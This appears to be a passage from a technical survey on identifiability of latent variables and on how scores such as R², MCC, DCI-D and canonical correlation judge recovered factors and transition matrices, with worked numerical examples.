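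For example, if two independent factors vary evenly between −1 and 1, their values fill a square. Rotating them by 45 degrees, as before, gives u₁ and u₂. u₁ reaches its maximum of 1.41 only when both factors equal 1, and then u₂ must be 0. But when u₁ is 0, u₂ can lie anywhere between −1.41 and 1.41. The rotated variables are uncorrelated but not independent, so a method that searches for independent variables can rule out these axes.

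Nonlinear mixing removes this advantage, as Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999. Their construction works for any two continuous measurements, such as people's height and weight. It replaces each person's height with its percentile, and each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The two percentiles are always independent, and anyone who knows the population's distribution of heights and weights can compute the original values from them. Starting with weight instead gives a different independent pair. Since independent variables can always be constructed, finding them is not evidence that they are the real sources.

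Training a network to reconstruct its input does not help either. Joshi and colleagues point out that if an encoder mixes its outputs in any invertible way and the decoder undoes the mixing, the reconstruction error stays the same.

Researchers have to narrow the class with assumptions. In *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) start from conditions that fix the factors only up to an arbitrary smooth invertible map. They then assume that the factors are independent and influence the data in a sparse pattern, which fixes each factor up to its own separate function. Where the starting conditions may fail, they derive an upper limit on the distance ε between the recovered factors and the nearest answer in the permitted class.

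Observing the factors over time can also help, but only if they evolve differently. *DSReg* (2026) cites a theorem by Klindt and colleagues about Gaussian factors that evolve as z⁺ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η, where η is fresh noise and ρ sets how persistent the factors are. A method trained to predict one observation's representation from another's recovers these factors only up to a rotation, because all the factors share the same ρ and rotated factors therefore evolve just as the originals do. If the two factors had different persistences ρ₁ and ρ₂, the rotated u₁ would have a correlation of (ρ₁ − ρ₂)/2 with u₂ one step later. The original factors have no such correlation, so it would reveal the rotation.

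### Rewriting a hidden-state process

Hidden states allow a similar freedom. An HMM gives the sequence x₁ … x_L the probability

ηT(x₁)T(x₂) … T(x_L)1

where η is now the starting belief and the other symbols are those of the belief update. Take any invertible matrix S. Replace η with ηS, every T(x) with S⁻¹T(x)S, and the column of ones with S⁻¹1. Each S in the product now stands next to an S⁻¹ and cancels, so no sequence changes its probability. Renumbering the states is the special case in which S is a permutation matrix. If every row of S sums to one, the column of ones also stays as it was.

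The two-state generator with symbols A and B, introduced at the start, shows how far this can go. Let S have the rows (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1.5). The matrices become:

| Current state | T(A): to states 1, 2 | T(B): to states 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original state 1 | 0.72, 0.08 | 0.18, 0.02 |
| Original state 2 | 0.06, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.56 |
| Rewritten state 1 | 0.68, 0.12 | 0.17, 0.03 |
| Rewritten state 2 | 0.22, 0.18 | 0.03, 0.57 |

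The rewritten model is a valid HMM. Its states persist with probabilities 0.85 and 0.75 instead of 0.9 and 0.7, and its state 2 emits B 60% of the time instead of 80%. In both models, 35% of all symbols are B, the symbol after a B is also B 47% of the time, and every longer sequence has the same probability under both. A network trained on the symbols receives data from the same distribution either way, so it would be unfair to mark a method down for returning 0.85 when the experimenter wrote 0.9.

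The difference between the beliefs is just as harmless. The rewritten belief in state 2 is always 1.5 times the original, so a linear probe fits both equally well. (The rewritten belief never exceeds 1, because an observer of the symbols is never more than about 62% sure of the original state 2.) The affine maps that Riechers and colleagues fitted from activations to beliefs allow for this rescaling.

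Most of this ambiguity disappears if we also require the symbol and the next state to be independent given the current state. The original model meets this requirement. The rewritten one does not, because its state 2 moves to state 1 with probability 0.55 after emitting A but only 0.05 after emitting B. Under this requirement, the only remaining freedom is to renumber the states. To see this, let T = T(A) + T(B). In the original model, T(A)T⁻¹ is a diagonal matrix containing the two probabilities of emitting A, 0.8 and 0.2. The rewriting turns it into S⁻¹T(A)T⁻¹S, which is diagonal only if S reorders and rescales the states, and the requirement that rows sum to one rules out rescaling.

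*Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) calls a model *generically identifiable up to label swapping* if the data determine it in this sense for almost all parameter values. The definition allows exceptions. For example, if both states emitted A 80% of the time, the data would be flips of a biased coin regardless of the transition matrix, so they could not determine that matrix.

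Renumbering and a change of basis both leave every prediction unchanged, along with the list of histories that lead to identical predictions. A belief halfway between two others stays halfway between them. The eigenvalues of the transition matrix, here 1 and 0.6, also stay the same, so they are a natural way to compare two matrices. The individual transition probabilities and the distances between beliefs can change.

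The eigenvalues are comparable only between models without surplus states. Suppose we split state 1 into two copies with the same emission probabilities. Each copy stays put with probability 0.8, moves to the other copy with probability 0.1, and moves to state 2 with probability 0.1. State 2 moves to each copy with probability 0.15. The symbols have the same distribution as before, but the transition matrix gains an eigenvalue of 0.7.

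In *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, Riechers and Elliott (2025) discard a model's surplus structure, meaning every part that no history reaches or that makes no difference to the future. They write the remainder in a standard form built from the probabilities of a few chosen sequences. Once the symbols have a fixed order, two models generate the same process exactly when their standard forms agree. Two models with at most n latent dimensions can also be checked by comparing the probabilities of all sequences of length 2n − 1. For the two models in the table, that means comparing eight sequences of three symbols.

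Some harmless rewritings are not linear. For example, converting the factored record of beliefs about independent factors to the joint record requires multiplying probabilities. The two records count as the same answer if any invertible map is allowed, but as different answers if only linear maps are. The experiment with five factors could test which record the networks used only because it applied the stricter, linear standard.

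### A resistor with four quantities and two degrees of freedom

All this presupposes an agreed list of true factors. Joshi and colleagues, who set out the three classes, use an electrical circuit to show that such a list is itself a choice. Current flows through a resistor while sensors record the circuit. Four quantities affect the readings: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Two laws connect them:

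R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α depends on the material. Take a resistor of 100 ohms at 20 °C whose resistance rises by 0.4% of that value per degree. At 45 °C it has 110 ohms, and a current of 0.1 amperes then requires 11 volts. Temperature and current fix the other two quantities, so the list has four entries but only two degrees of freedom.

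Voltage follows from current and resistance, but a method that finds a voltage feature has still found something real. One that finds only temperature and current has also captured everything. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task, and that nobody can determine it from the representation.

This makes it hard to count successes. A method that finds temperature and resistance has found two of the four listed factors, as has one that finds temperature and current, but the first has learned nothing about the current. A feature that follows temperature follows resistance equally well, since each is a straight-line function of the other. A method might also find the power that the resistor gives off as heat (I²R, or 1.1 watts in this example), which is as physical as the four listed factors but matches none of them.

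Hidden-state processes pose the same choice. RRXOR has five generator states and 36 beliefs, and both lists describe it correctly.

### Are the true variables privileged?

In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues conclude from ambiguities like these that ground-truth variables in general are formal reference variables for specifying what is recoverable, rather than privileged entities. On this view, hidden variables are like Cartesian and polar coordinates, which describe the same geometry in two ways. ICA gives this view some support, because researchers can define it without hidden sources, as a search for projections of the data that are as independent as possible.

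If a network is given only the training data, there is no more reason to treat the original state table as what it should have learned than the rewritten model's table, because both models would have produced the same data. This holds for synthetic data even though the experimenter wrote the generator and the computer stored the number of the current state while it ran. That state was surely real, but it is a fact about the sampling program.

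A more serious objection comes from interventions. Heating the circuit raises its resistance, but fitting a resistor with a higher resistance does not heat the room. Temperature and resistance are therefore not interchangeable coordinates, even if each determines the other in every recorded measurement. Likewise, an experimenter who could force the original generator into state 2 would see B 80% of the time, while state 2 of the rewritten model emits B only 60% of the time. Joshi and colleagues' account allows for this, since they hold that what is identifiable depends on the available interactions. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Experiments of this kind can show that one set of variables is better than another, which passive observation of symbols often cannot do.

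Under the reference view, a researcher who is free to choose the equivalence class can make almost any result a success. For example, if the class allows every smooth invertible map and the input determines the factors, an unprocessed copy of the input counts as recovering them. The researcher therefore has to derive the class from the data and the stated assumptions before seeing the result.

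## Scores for agreement between learned and true variables

After deriving the equivalence class, a researcher needs a score that gives the maximum value to every answer in the class and a lower value to any answer outside it. The common scores target different classes, and researchers often choose one out of habit. Joshi and colleagues, who set out the three classes described above, also reviewed 62 conference papers on recovering hidden factors. The most common score was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), used in 25 papers, followed by R² in nine and a score called DCI in two.

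One small example is enough to compare these scores. Two true factors, z₁ and z₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and a method returns two learned variables, or *codes*:

c₁ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ and c₂ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂

The codes keep all the information about the two factors, but each code mixes both. They are correct if the class allows any linear mix of the factors, but not if each code must represent a single factor.

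### R² from a linear probe

R² measures how well a linear probe predicts the factors from the codes. The researcher fits the probe by least squares on one part of the data and then computes, on another part,

R² = 1 − (squared prediction errors) / (squared distances of the factors from their mean)

with both quantities summed over the samples. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), which spells out the algorithms for R² and MCC step by step, sets no lower limit on R². Negative values arise when a probe predicts new data worse than the mean would.

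In the example, the probe can undo the mixing exactly:

z₁ = (0.8c₁ − 0.6c₂)/0.28 and z₂ = (0.8c₂ − 0.6c₁)/0.28

These formulas hold for every sample, so R² is 1 whatever the correlation between the factors. Any other invertible linear mix would also score 1, because the probe can undo it. R² can therefore test whether a method has recovered the factors up to an invertible linear mix, but not whether it has separated them.

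When the codes are noisy, R² also depends on the correlation between the factors. Suppose we add independent noise to each code with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 1% of the code's variance. To recover z₁, the probe has to subtract two codes that are nearly the same, which magnifies the noise, and R² drops to 0.90 for independent factors. If the factors correlate at 0.9, R² is 0.96, because the probe can predict both factors fairly well from their sum.

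A single R² for several factors can either pool the squared errors over all variables or average the separate R² values. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, use pooling, which gives more weight to variables with a large variance. If two independent factors have variances of 9 and 1 and the codes contain only the first, the pooled R² is 0.9 but the average is 0.5. Reporting a separate R² for each factor avoids this ambiguity.

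### MCC and one-to-one matching

MCC compares the variables in pairs. The researcher computes the absolute correlation between every factor and every code, uses Hungarian matching to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and averages over the matched pairs. For d factors and d codes,

MCC = (1/d) × the largest possible sum of |corr(zⱼ, c_π(j))| over all pairings π

With independent factors, both codes in the example have a variance of 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The first factor correlates with c₁ at 0.8 and with c₂ at 0.6, and these values are swapped for the second factor. The best pairing therefore gives an MCC of 0.80.

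Now let the factors correlate at ρ. The code c₁ then follows z₁ partly through z₂, and the matched correlation becomes

(0.8 + 0.6ρ) / √(1 + 0.96ρ)

The score is 0.90 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.98 at ρ = 0.9, although the mixing is the same in both cases. Someone who saw only the 0.98 would conclude that the method had separated the factors almost perfectly.

Joshi and colleagues derive formulas of this kind and conclude that MCC approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1, even though the codes stay mixed. Their formulas also allow an exception, the codes z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. For independent factors, each of these codes correlates with each factor at 0.71 in absolute value, so MCC is also 0.71. At ρ = 0.9, the sum correlates with each factor at 0.97, but the difference contains only what the factors do not share and correlates with each at just 0.22. One-to-one matching must pair one factor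 with the difference, so MCC falls to 0.60. A negative correlation can also lower the score. For the original codes, MCC falls to a minimum of 0.66 at ρ = −0.75, then rises towards 1 as ρ approaches −1. Because the effect of correlation depends on both its value and how the codes mix the factors, no fixed correction for correlated factors can work.

MCC is 1 when the learned variables are relabelled or rescaled versions of the true ones, because neither change affects the size of a correlation. It is invariant to component-wise transformations only when they are straight-line. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on identifiable neural networks that uses MCC as its main score, wrongly describes it as invariant to component-wise transformations in general and gives squaring as an example. If z follows a standard Gaussian distribution, z and z² have a correlation of exactly 0, and even z³, which is invertible,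 correlates with z at only 0.77. Replacing the ordinary (Pearson) correlation with Spearman's, which uses ranks instead of values, restores a score of 1 for z³ and for any other curve that only rises or only falls, so the rank version suits the class that allows each factor its own invertible curve.

A related score for dictionaries compares directions instead of variables. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) match learned directions one-to-one with true directions and average the cosine similarities of the pairs. They keep the sign of each similarity because opposite directions represent different features when a feature's weight cannot be negative.

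### Disentanglement, or DCI-D

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that a researcher can compute from one set of probes. DCI-D, the disentanglement score, measures whether each code serves only one factor. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) define it in *DCI-ES*.

1. Fit a probe that predicts the factors from the codes.
2. Give each code an importance for each factor. With a linear probe this can be the absolute weight, divided by the total over all codes so that the importances for one factor sum to 1.
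3. For each code i, work out the share pᵢⱼ of its importance that goes to factor j, and compute Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ, where the base of the logarithm is the number of factors. Dᵢ is 1 if all the importance goes to one factor and 0 if it is spread evenly.
4. Average the Dᵢ, weighting each code by its total importance.

In the example, the weights come from the unmixing formulas. For z₁ they are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, so c₁ gets an importance of 0.57 and c₂ gets 0.43. For z₂ the two are reversed. Both codes therefore split their importance almost evenly, and DCI-D is 0.015. The correlation between the factors does not affect this score, because the unmixing formulas do not depend on it.

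DCI-D is far from linear in the amount of mixing. When the factors are independent, the slightly mixed codes z₁ + 0.1z₂ and 0.1z₁ + z₂ have an MCC of 0.995 but a DCI-D of only 0.56. Reading that 0.56 as "about half separated" would greatly overstate the mixing.

Completeness uses the same calculation in the other direction to measure whether a factor depends on a single code, and informativeness measures how well the probe predicts the factors. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with a linear probe and equal numbers of codes and factors, the codes are the factors up to order and sign if all three scores equal 1. Scale doesn't matter because they standardise every variable first. With a nonlinear probe, they can conclude only that each factor is related to its own code by a curve, which may differ between factors. This weaker result also requires a measure of importance that is zero only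 when the probe does not use a code. Some popular measures fail this condition because positive and negative effects can cancel.

### Canonical correlation between subspaces

Canonical correlation analysis finds the linear combination of the codes and the linear combination of the factors that correlate most strongly with each other. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation. The second comes from the best pair of combinations that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2024) explain in *Canonical Correlation Analysis* that the linear combinations of the codes form one subspace, those of the factors form another, and the canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. The mean of the canonical correlations is a common summary score.

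In the example, the two subspaces coincide, so both canonical correlations are 1. Mixing the codes or the factors linearly doesn't change these correlations, so their mean targets the same class as R². The mean is useful when theory fixes a group of factors but not the axes within it. *Structured Latent Modeling for Supervised Multimodal Information Decomposition* (2026) uses synthetic data from several independent blocks of Gaussian factors, with four factors per block in the main set-up. It reports the mean canonical correlation because the model determines the factors in a block only up to rotation.

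| Score | Original codes, ρ = 0 | Original codes, ρ = 0.9 | Sum and difference, ρ = 0 | Sum and difference, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MCC | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| DCI-D, linear probe | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |

R² and canonical correlation can differ when the codes are imperfect. With the same noise as before, the average squared canonical correlation is 0.90 for independent factors, equal to R². When the factors correlate at 0.9, it falls to 0.64, while R² rises to 0.96. Most of the variation now lies along the sum of the factors, which the codes capture well, and very little lies along the difference, which is mostly obscured by noise. R² weights these two directions by their variance, whereas canonical correlation counts them equally. R² therefore measures how much of the factors' variation the codes explain,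 and canonical correlation measures how many of the factors' independent directions they capture.

Kornblith and colleagues object to scores that stay the same under every linear mix, because such scores don't depend on the scale of a direction in a network. Two networks then get the same score whether they agree only in the directions with most of the variance or only in those with hardly any. A probe's R² likewise doesn't depend on the scale of directions in the activations, which is how Emneby and colleagues could find the Mess3 fractal in directions that barely affected the output. Kornblith and colleagues recommend centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities between inputs and is affected by stretching but not rotation. In the worked example, linear CKA rises from 0.72 for independent factors to almost 1 at ρ = 0.9, so it is as sensitive to the correlation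 as MCC is.

### Correlated, missing and surplus variables

Joshi and colleagues tested the scores without training any networks. They sampled the factors, computed the codes from formulas and then scored the codes. They therefore knew the correct result in advance and could attribute any wrong result to the score rather than to training. Most of their tests used five factors and 1,000 samples, averaged over five runs.

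The first test makes the factors correlated and keeps the mixing the same. As in the worked example, MCC rises for mixed codes, up to 0.97, and the problem gets worse with more factors. R² stays at 1. DCI-D separates mixed from unmixed codes better than MCC does, but even moderate mixing brings it close to zero, so mixed codes that contain all the information score about the same as useless ones.

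If two factors are nearly identical in the data, a code that mixes them is nearly identical to each, so a correlation of 0.98 is accurate, but only for that data. The correlation for the same codes falls to 0.80 on data in which the factors vary independently. A researcher who wrote the generating process can often produce such data and compute MCC on it, although a trained network may also behave differently on inputs unlike its training data.

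The second test removes some of the ten factors from the codes and keeps perfect copies of the rest. MCC stays at 1 even when only one factor is left, because it averages over matched pairs and a missing factor forms no pair. Dividing by the total number of factors instead would give 0.1. If the factors are independent, average R² falls in proportion to the number left, reaching about 0.1 when one remains. It falls less when the factors are correlated. If two factors correlate at 0.9 and the codes contain only one, the average R² is still about 0.9.

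The paper includes a proof that DCI-D approaches 1 however many factors are missing, because a factor that no code can predict receives no importance and therefore no weight. In one of the plotted experiments, however, DCI-D declines steadily as factors disappear. The difference may come from how the importances are scaled. Under Eastwood and colleagues' definition, the importances for each factor sum to 1 even if the probe cannot predict that factor, so a missing factor still adds meaningless importance across the codes and lowers their scores.

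A code can omit a factor without losing information if the other factors determine it, as a resistor's current and resistance determine its voltage. When one factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI-D, computed with nonlinear probes, correctly stayed near 1 for codes that omitted the cube. When the redundant factor depended jointly on two others, both scores fell as though information had been lost. This failure comes as much from the probe as from the score, since a probe flexible enough to combine the two factors could in principle predict the third.

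The third test adds codes. Suppose a factor z varies evenly between −π and π, and the codes are sin z and cos z. Together they determine z exactly, but the better of the two correlates with it at only 0.78, and MCC counts only one code per factor. In Joshi and colleagues' version, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the codes contained all the information about the factors throughout. DCI-D stayed near 1 in this case. But when every code was a linear mix of all the factors, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten, wrongly suggesting that the method had become better at separating factors. This is probably because a large set of random mixes contains some that happen to lie close to a single factor, and the probe relies on those. The only extra codes that affected none of the scores were rescaled copies of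 a factor.

### Why noise scores above zero

In the last test, the codes are random numbers unrelated to the factors, so every score should be near 0. R² was near 0 because the probe is tested on held-out samples. DCI-D was moderately inflated when there were many codes relative to the number of samples. MCC was about 0.3 with a tenth as many codes as samples, 0.83 with half as many, and 0.95 with equal numbers.

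The cause is the search for the best match. If a factor and a code are independent, their true correlation is 0, but in n samples the measured correlation scatters around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The chance that its absolute value exceeds t is roughly e^(−nt²/2). Among m noise codes, the expected number above t is therefore roughly m × e^(−nt²/2), which equals one when

t = √(2 ln m / n)

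The best of the m codes will thus typically correlate with the factor at around this level. If there are many more codes than factors, two factors rarely have the same best match, so each factor's match is about this good. Averaging over the factors does not remove the inflation, since every term is inflated in the same way.

This rough argument agrees with an exact result. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*, prove that the largest correlation among all pairs of p independent variables approaches 2√(ln p / n). This is larger than the rough estimate by a factor of √2 because the maximum is taken over about p²/2 pairs instead of m. The result holds even when there are far more variables than samples, provided that ln p remains small compared with n.

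Joshi and colleagues call MCC unreliable when the ratio of codes to samples, m/n, exceeds 0.1. Their formula does not support a fixed cutoff. Ten codes and 100 samples give a floor of 0.21, but 4,096 codes and 40,960 samples, which have the same ratio, give 0.02. Doubling the samples lowers the floor by 29%, while doubling the codes from 64 to 128 raises it by only 8%. Their warning still holds for small samples. Testing a language model with 4,096 numbers in its activations on 300 inputs gives a floor of about 0.24.

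The formula also fails to account for the 0.83. The values that Joshi and colleagues list beside their measurements fit ten codes, and therefore 20 samples, for which the formula gives a floor of 0.48. They attribute the gap to the approximation being loose for small m and to correlations having heavier tails in small samples. But with 20 samples, the largest of ten chance correlations averages only a little over 0.4, and one-to-one matching can at best pair every factor with its most correlated code. They may have computed MCC on the fifth of the data that they set aside for testing the probes, which would be four samples, few enough for noise to score above 0.8. The inflation is real, but the 0.83 is therefore a poor guide to what noise would score in another experiment.

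Here n is the number of independent samples. Successive positions in a sequence from a hidden Markov model are dependent, so if both the factor and the code change slowly, 10,000 positions may be equivalent to far fewer than 10,000 independent samples.

Canonical correlation has an even higher floor, because it searches over all linear combinations instead of single codes. Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulate two independent sets of 100 and 150 Gaussian variables with 500 samples. All the true canonical correlations are 0, but by their formulas the largest measured one should be about 0.86. A linear probe fitted to 150 codes and scored on the same 500 samples would explain about 30% of the variance of an unrelated factor, since 150 is 30% of 500. Kornblith and colleagues show that when there are at least as many codes as samples, a score that is unchanged by every invertible linear transformation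 of the codes cannot distinguish one set of codes from another.

Scoring on new data removes most of the inflation. *ICE-BeeM* chooses the pairing on one half of its test data and computes MCC on the other. A noise code that was paired by chance on the first half has no advantage on the second, where its absolute correlation averages about 0.8/√n, or 0.07 for 150 samples. Researchers can also measure the score expected by chance directly. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which matches features found by different methods in social media posts, shuffles each feature's values across the posts and repeats the matching many times. It accepts a real match only if the similarity exceeds a high quantile of the similarities from the shuffled data.

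### Which score for which claim

| Claim | Suitable score | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The codes contain every factor, in some linear mix | R² on new data, for each factor separately | Correlated factors conceal a missing one, and curved codes lower the score |
| A group of codes spans the same space as a group of factors | Mean canonical correlation | Few samples inflate it, and it counts faint directions fully |
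| Each code is one factor in different units | MCC with Pearson correlation | Correlated factors, missing factors and few samples |
| Each code is one factor, possibly along a curve | MCC with Spearman correlation | The same, and factors spread over several codes |
| No code serves two factors | DCI-D | Missing factors and surplus codes |

Recent papers often choose between MCC and R² this way. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* reports MCC for its result on recovering each factor separately and R² for its weaker result on recovering only a subspace. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) uses MCC where each code should match one factor, and R² where only a block of codes should match a block of factors. It computes R² for blocks after fitting a regression from the codes to the factors, because the theory doesn't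 determine the transformation within a block.

No row of the table covers every kind of failure, so a single score can have several explanations. An MCC of 0.80 could come from linear mixing, curved codes, factors spread over several codes, or noise in a very small sample. If the held-out R² is 1, only linear mixing remains possible, and if it is near 0, noise is the likely explanation. If the Spearman version of MCC is close to 1, the codes are curved. An MCC of 1 with an R² of 0.1 suggests missing factors. Eastwood and colleagues recommend their set of scores for the same reason, since the lowest score indicates what kind of mismatch to look for.

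Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, R² and DCI-D reliable when the factors are independent and there are as many factors as codes. They prefer R² when the factors are correlated. They trust no single score when there are more codes than factors, and advise computing several and comparing them with a case where the numbers are equal. They also advise scoring a random encoder with the same numbers of codes, factors and samples, to show how much of each score noise alone would produce.

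## What a correlation between a learned and a true matrix shows

The scores above compare a learned variable with a true one across many samples. Many methods instead return a matrix, with one number for every pair of items. The items can be the states of a process, as in the transition matrices that Abdullah X recovered by clustering, or positions in a sequence, as when researchers treat a transformer's attention weights as a map of which position depends on which. In biology the items are often genes, and each number is an estimate of how strongly one gene affects another. The numbers can also be distances, such as those between beliefs that Shai and colleagues compared for RRXOR, or those around a ring of states in Jerpelea's study of steered text.

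Researchers usually score such a matrix by listing its entries and those of the true matrix in the same order, then computing the correlation between the two lists. Two matrices for n items give n² pairs of numbers, but distance matrices give only n(n − 1)/2 useful pairs because they are symmetric and have zeros on the diagonal. When the true matrix contains only ones and zeros, as a graph's adjacency matrix does, researchers often report AUROC instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true link has a higher learned score than a randomly chosen pair without a link, so 0.5 is chance.

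### One chain and three wrong answers

Suppose a process moves around a ring of four states. At each step it stays put with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves one place forward, with state 4 leading back to state 1. Each state always emits its own symbol, so the states are visible and their names are fixed.

All four states behave alike, so one row describes the whole matrix. The table gives the true row and three wrong rows that a method might return. Its second column lists the probabilities of staying, moving one place forward, moving two places, and moving one place back.

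| Chain | Row | Correlation, all 16 entries | Correlation, off the diagonal | KL from the truth, in nats | Eigenvalues other than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 ± 0.25i, 0.50 |
| Backward | 0.75, 0, 0, 0.25 | 0.83 | −0.50 | infinite | 0.75 ± 0.25i, 0.50 |
| Directionless | 0.75, 0.083, 0.083, 0.083 | 0.94 | undefined | 0.27 | 0.67 (three times) |
| Blurred | 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.15 ± 0.05i, 0.10 |

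The backward chain has every direction wrong, yet its matrix correlates with the true one at 0.83. Each row sums to 1, so the average entry is 0.25, and the correlation depends on the products of the two matrices' deviations from that average. The true matrix has 0.25 at the forward steps and the backward matrix has 0.25 at the backward steps, so these entries add nothing to the sum of products. The diagonal contributes 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, and the two-place moves, which have probability zero in both chains, contribute 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25. Dividing the total of 1.25 by the sum of squared deviations, which is 1.5 for each matrix, gives 0.83. With the diagonal left out, the correlation is −0.5.

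Comparing eigenvalues won't expose the mistake either, because the backward matrix is the transpose of the true one, and a matrix and its transpose always have the same eigenvalues. A researcher who confuses rows with columns will get this backward matrix.

The directionless chain matches the true matrix only in how states persist, yet it scores 0.94. A correlation over all entries can therefore be very high even when a method has found only that states tend to last.

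In the blurred chain, every entry equals 0.2 plus 0.2 times the true entry. Correlation does not depend on shifts or rescaling, so it is exactly 1, even among the off-diagonal entries alone. But the blurred chain has lost most of its memory. In the true chain, the slowest-decaying imbalance between the states shrinks to 79% of its size at each step (the modulus of the eigenvalues 0.75 ± 0.25i), so about half of it remains after three steps. In the blurred chain it shrinks to 16% per step, and 0.4% remains after three. The KL divergence is 0.57 nats, compared with 0.82 for a predictor that ignores the past. A simple remedy is to also report the slope of the regression of learned entries on true entries. Here the slope is 0.2, the same factor by which these eigenvalues shrink.

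KL divergence is positive for all three wrong chains, but it is infinite for the backward chain because that chain gives probability zero to a move that happens. Researchers avoid this by adding a small constant to every entry, but the score then depends mainly on the constant. It is about 0.8 nats with a constant of 0.01 and 1.4 nats with 0.001. KL divergence can also be tiny when the long-run behaviour is badly wrong. Suppose a two-state process stays put with probability 0.99, and a method returns 0.98. The divergence is only 0.003 nats, although the true process stays in a state for 100 steps on average and the learned one for 50. The eigenvalues, 0.98 and 0.96, make this difference easy to see.

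All of this assumes that the states are visible. If they were hidden, the backward chain would be a correct answer, because swapping the names of states 2 and 4 turns it into the true chain. The blurred chain would still be wrong, because no renaming turns it into the true chain. The same correlation of 0.83 can therefore describe a complete success or a serious error, depending on which matrices count as equivalent.

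### Shuffling the labels

The 16 matrix entries are not independent samples, so the standard p-value for the backward chain's correlation of 0.83, which is below 0.0001, is not valid. Each row sums to 1, so it contains only three free numbers, and a single misidentified state changes a whole row and a whole column, which is seven of the 16 entries. Distances between states are not independent either. Eight states give 28 distances, and each state is involved in seven of them.

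A permutation test deals with this by randomly renaming the states of the learned matrix, moving each row together with its column, and computing the correlation again. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of correlations for a matrix with the same internal structure but meaningless names. The p-value is the share of renamings that give a correlation at least as high as the original. Ecologists call this the Mantel test when the matrices contain distances, and social network researchers call it the quadratic assignment procedure.

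The four-state ring has only 24 renamings, few enough to check by hand. The true matrix has a correlation of 1 with four of its renamed copies, 0.875 with 16 and 0.833 with the other four, for an average of 0.89. The backward chain's 0.83 is therefore the lowest score any renaming can produce, and its p-value is 1. Using only the off-diagonal entries changes the three correlations to 1, −0.125 and −0.5. Their average over all 24 renamings is then exactly zero, which is a good reason to report the off-diagonal correlation.

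The test also has little power with few states. On a ring of four states, even a perfect copy of the true matrix has a p-value of 4/24, or 0.17, because rotating the state names around the ring leaves the matrix unchanged. On a ring of eight states, a perfect copy would have a p-value of 8/40,320, or 0.0002.

With hidden states, the researcher also has to pair the learned states with the true ones. Choosing the pairing that maximises the correlation makes the permutation test useless. If the researcher repeats the search after each shuffle, the search undoes the shuffle and finds the same maximum every time. If the researcher doesn't repeat it, the test compares a maximised correlation with correlations that were not maximised. The researcher has to choose the pairing using other data, as in Abdullah X's test.

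### The same chain in three transformers

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three one-layer transformers on the four-state ring from different random starting points, using 3,000 sequences of 32 symbols. Schiffman wanted to know what such networks have in common when their weights differ, and looked for an *algorithmic core*, a small set of directions in activation space that is necessary and sufficient for a network to perform its task. The method has four steps.

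1. Record the activations, and compute how much each of the network's outputs changes when each activation changes slightly.
2. Find the directions along which the activations vary a lot *and* the outputs respond strongly. These directions form the candidate core.
3. Delete everything outside the core and check that accuracy holds up, then delete the core itself and check that accuracy collapses.
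4. Let z_t be the activation at position t, expressed in the core's coordinates with the mean subtracted. Fit a matrix A by least squares so that Az_t is as close as possible to z_{t+1}, and compute its eigenvalues.

The weights of the three networks had almost zero cosine similarity. In each network, the method found a core that used three of the 64 available dimensions. All three networks predicted 74.8% of symbols correctly, both with the full activations and with the core alone. After Schiffman deleted the core, they predicted between 24% and 26% correctly.

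The angles between the cores were 76 to 89 degrees, and their overlap was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Canonical correlations between them were still high. Schiffman gives the mean as near 0.99, though the listed values average between 0.975 and 0.985. The eigenvalues of A closely matched the chain's. Every network had 0.75 ± 0.25i, and the remaining eigenvalue was 0.51, 0.49 or 0.48, compared with a true value of 0.50. Schiffman concludes that the networks represent the chain's dynamics internally, up to a change of coordinates.

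The cores' near-orthogonality is about what chance would produce, since two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have an average overlap of 3/64, or 0.047. Training doesn't align the axes of one network with those of another, and weights expressed in unrelated axes will have a cosine similarity near zero even if the networks compute the same thing. These two measurements show that comparing raw coordinates across networks is uninformative, so they don't show that the networks work differently.

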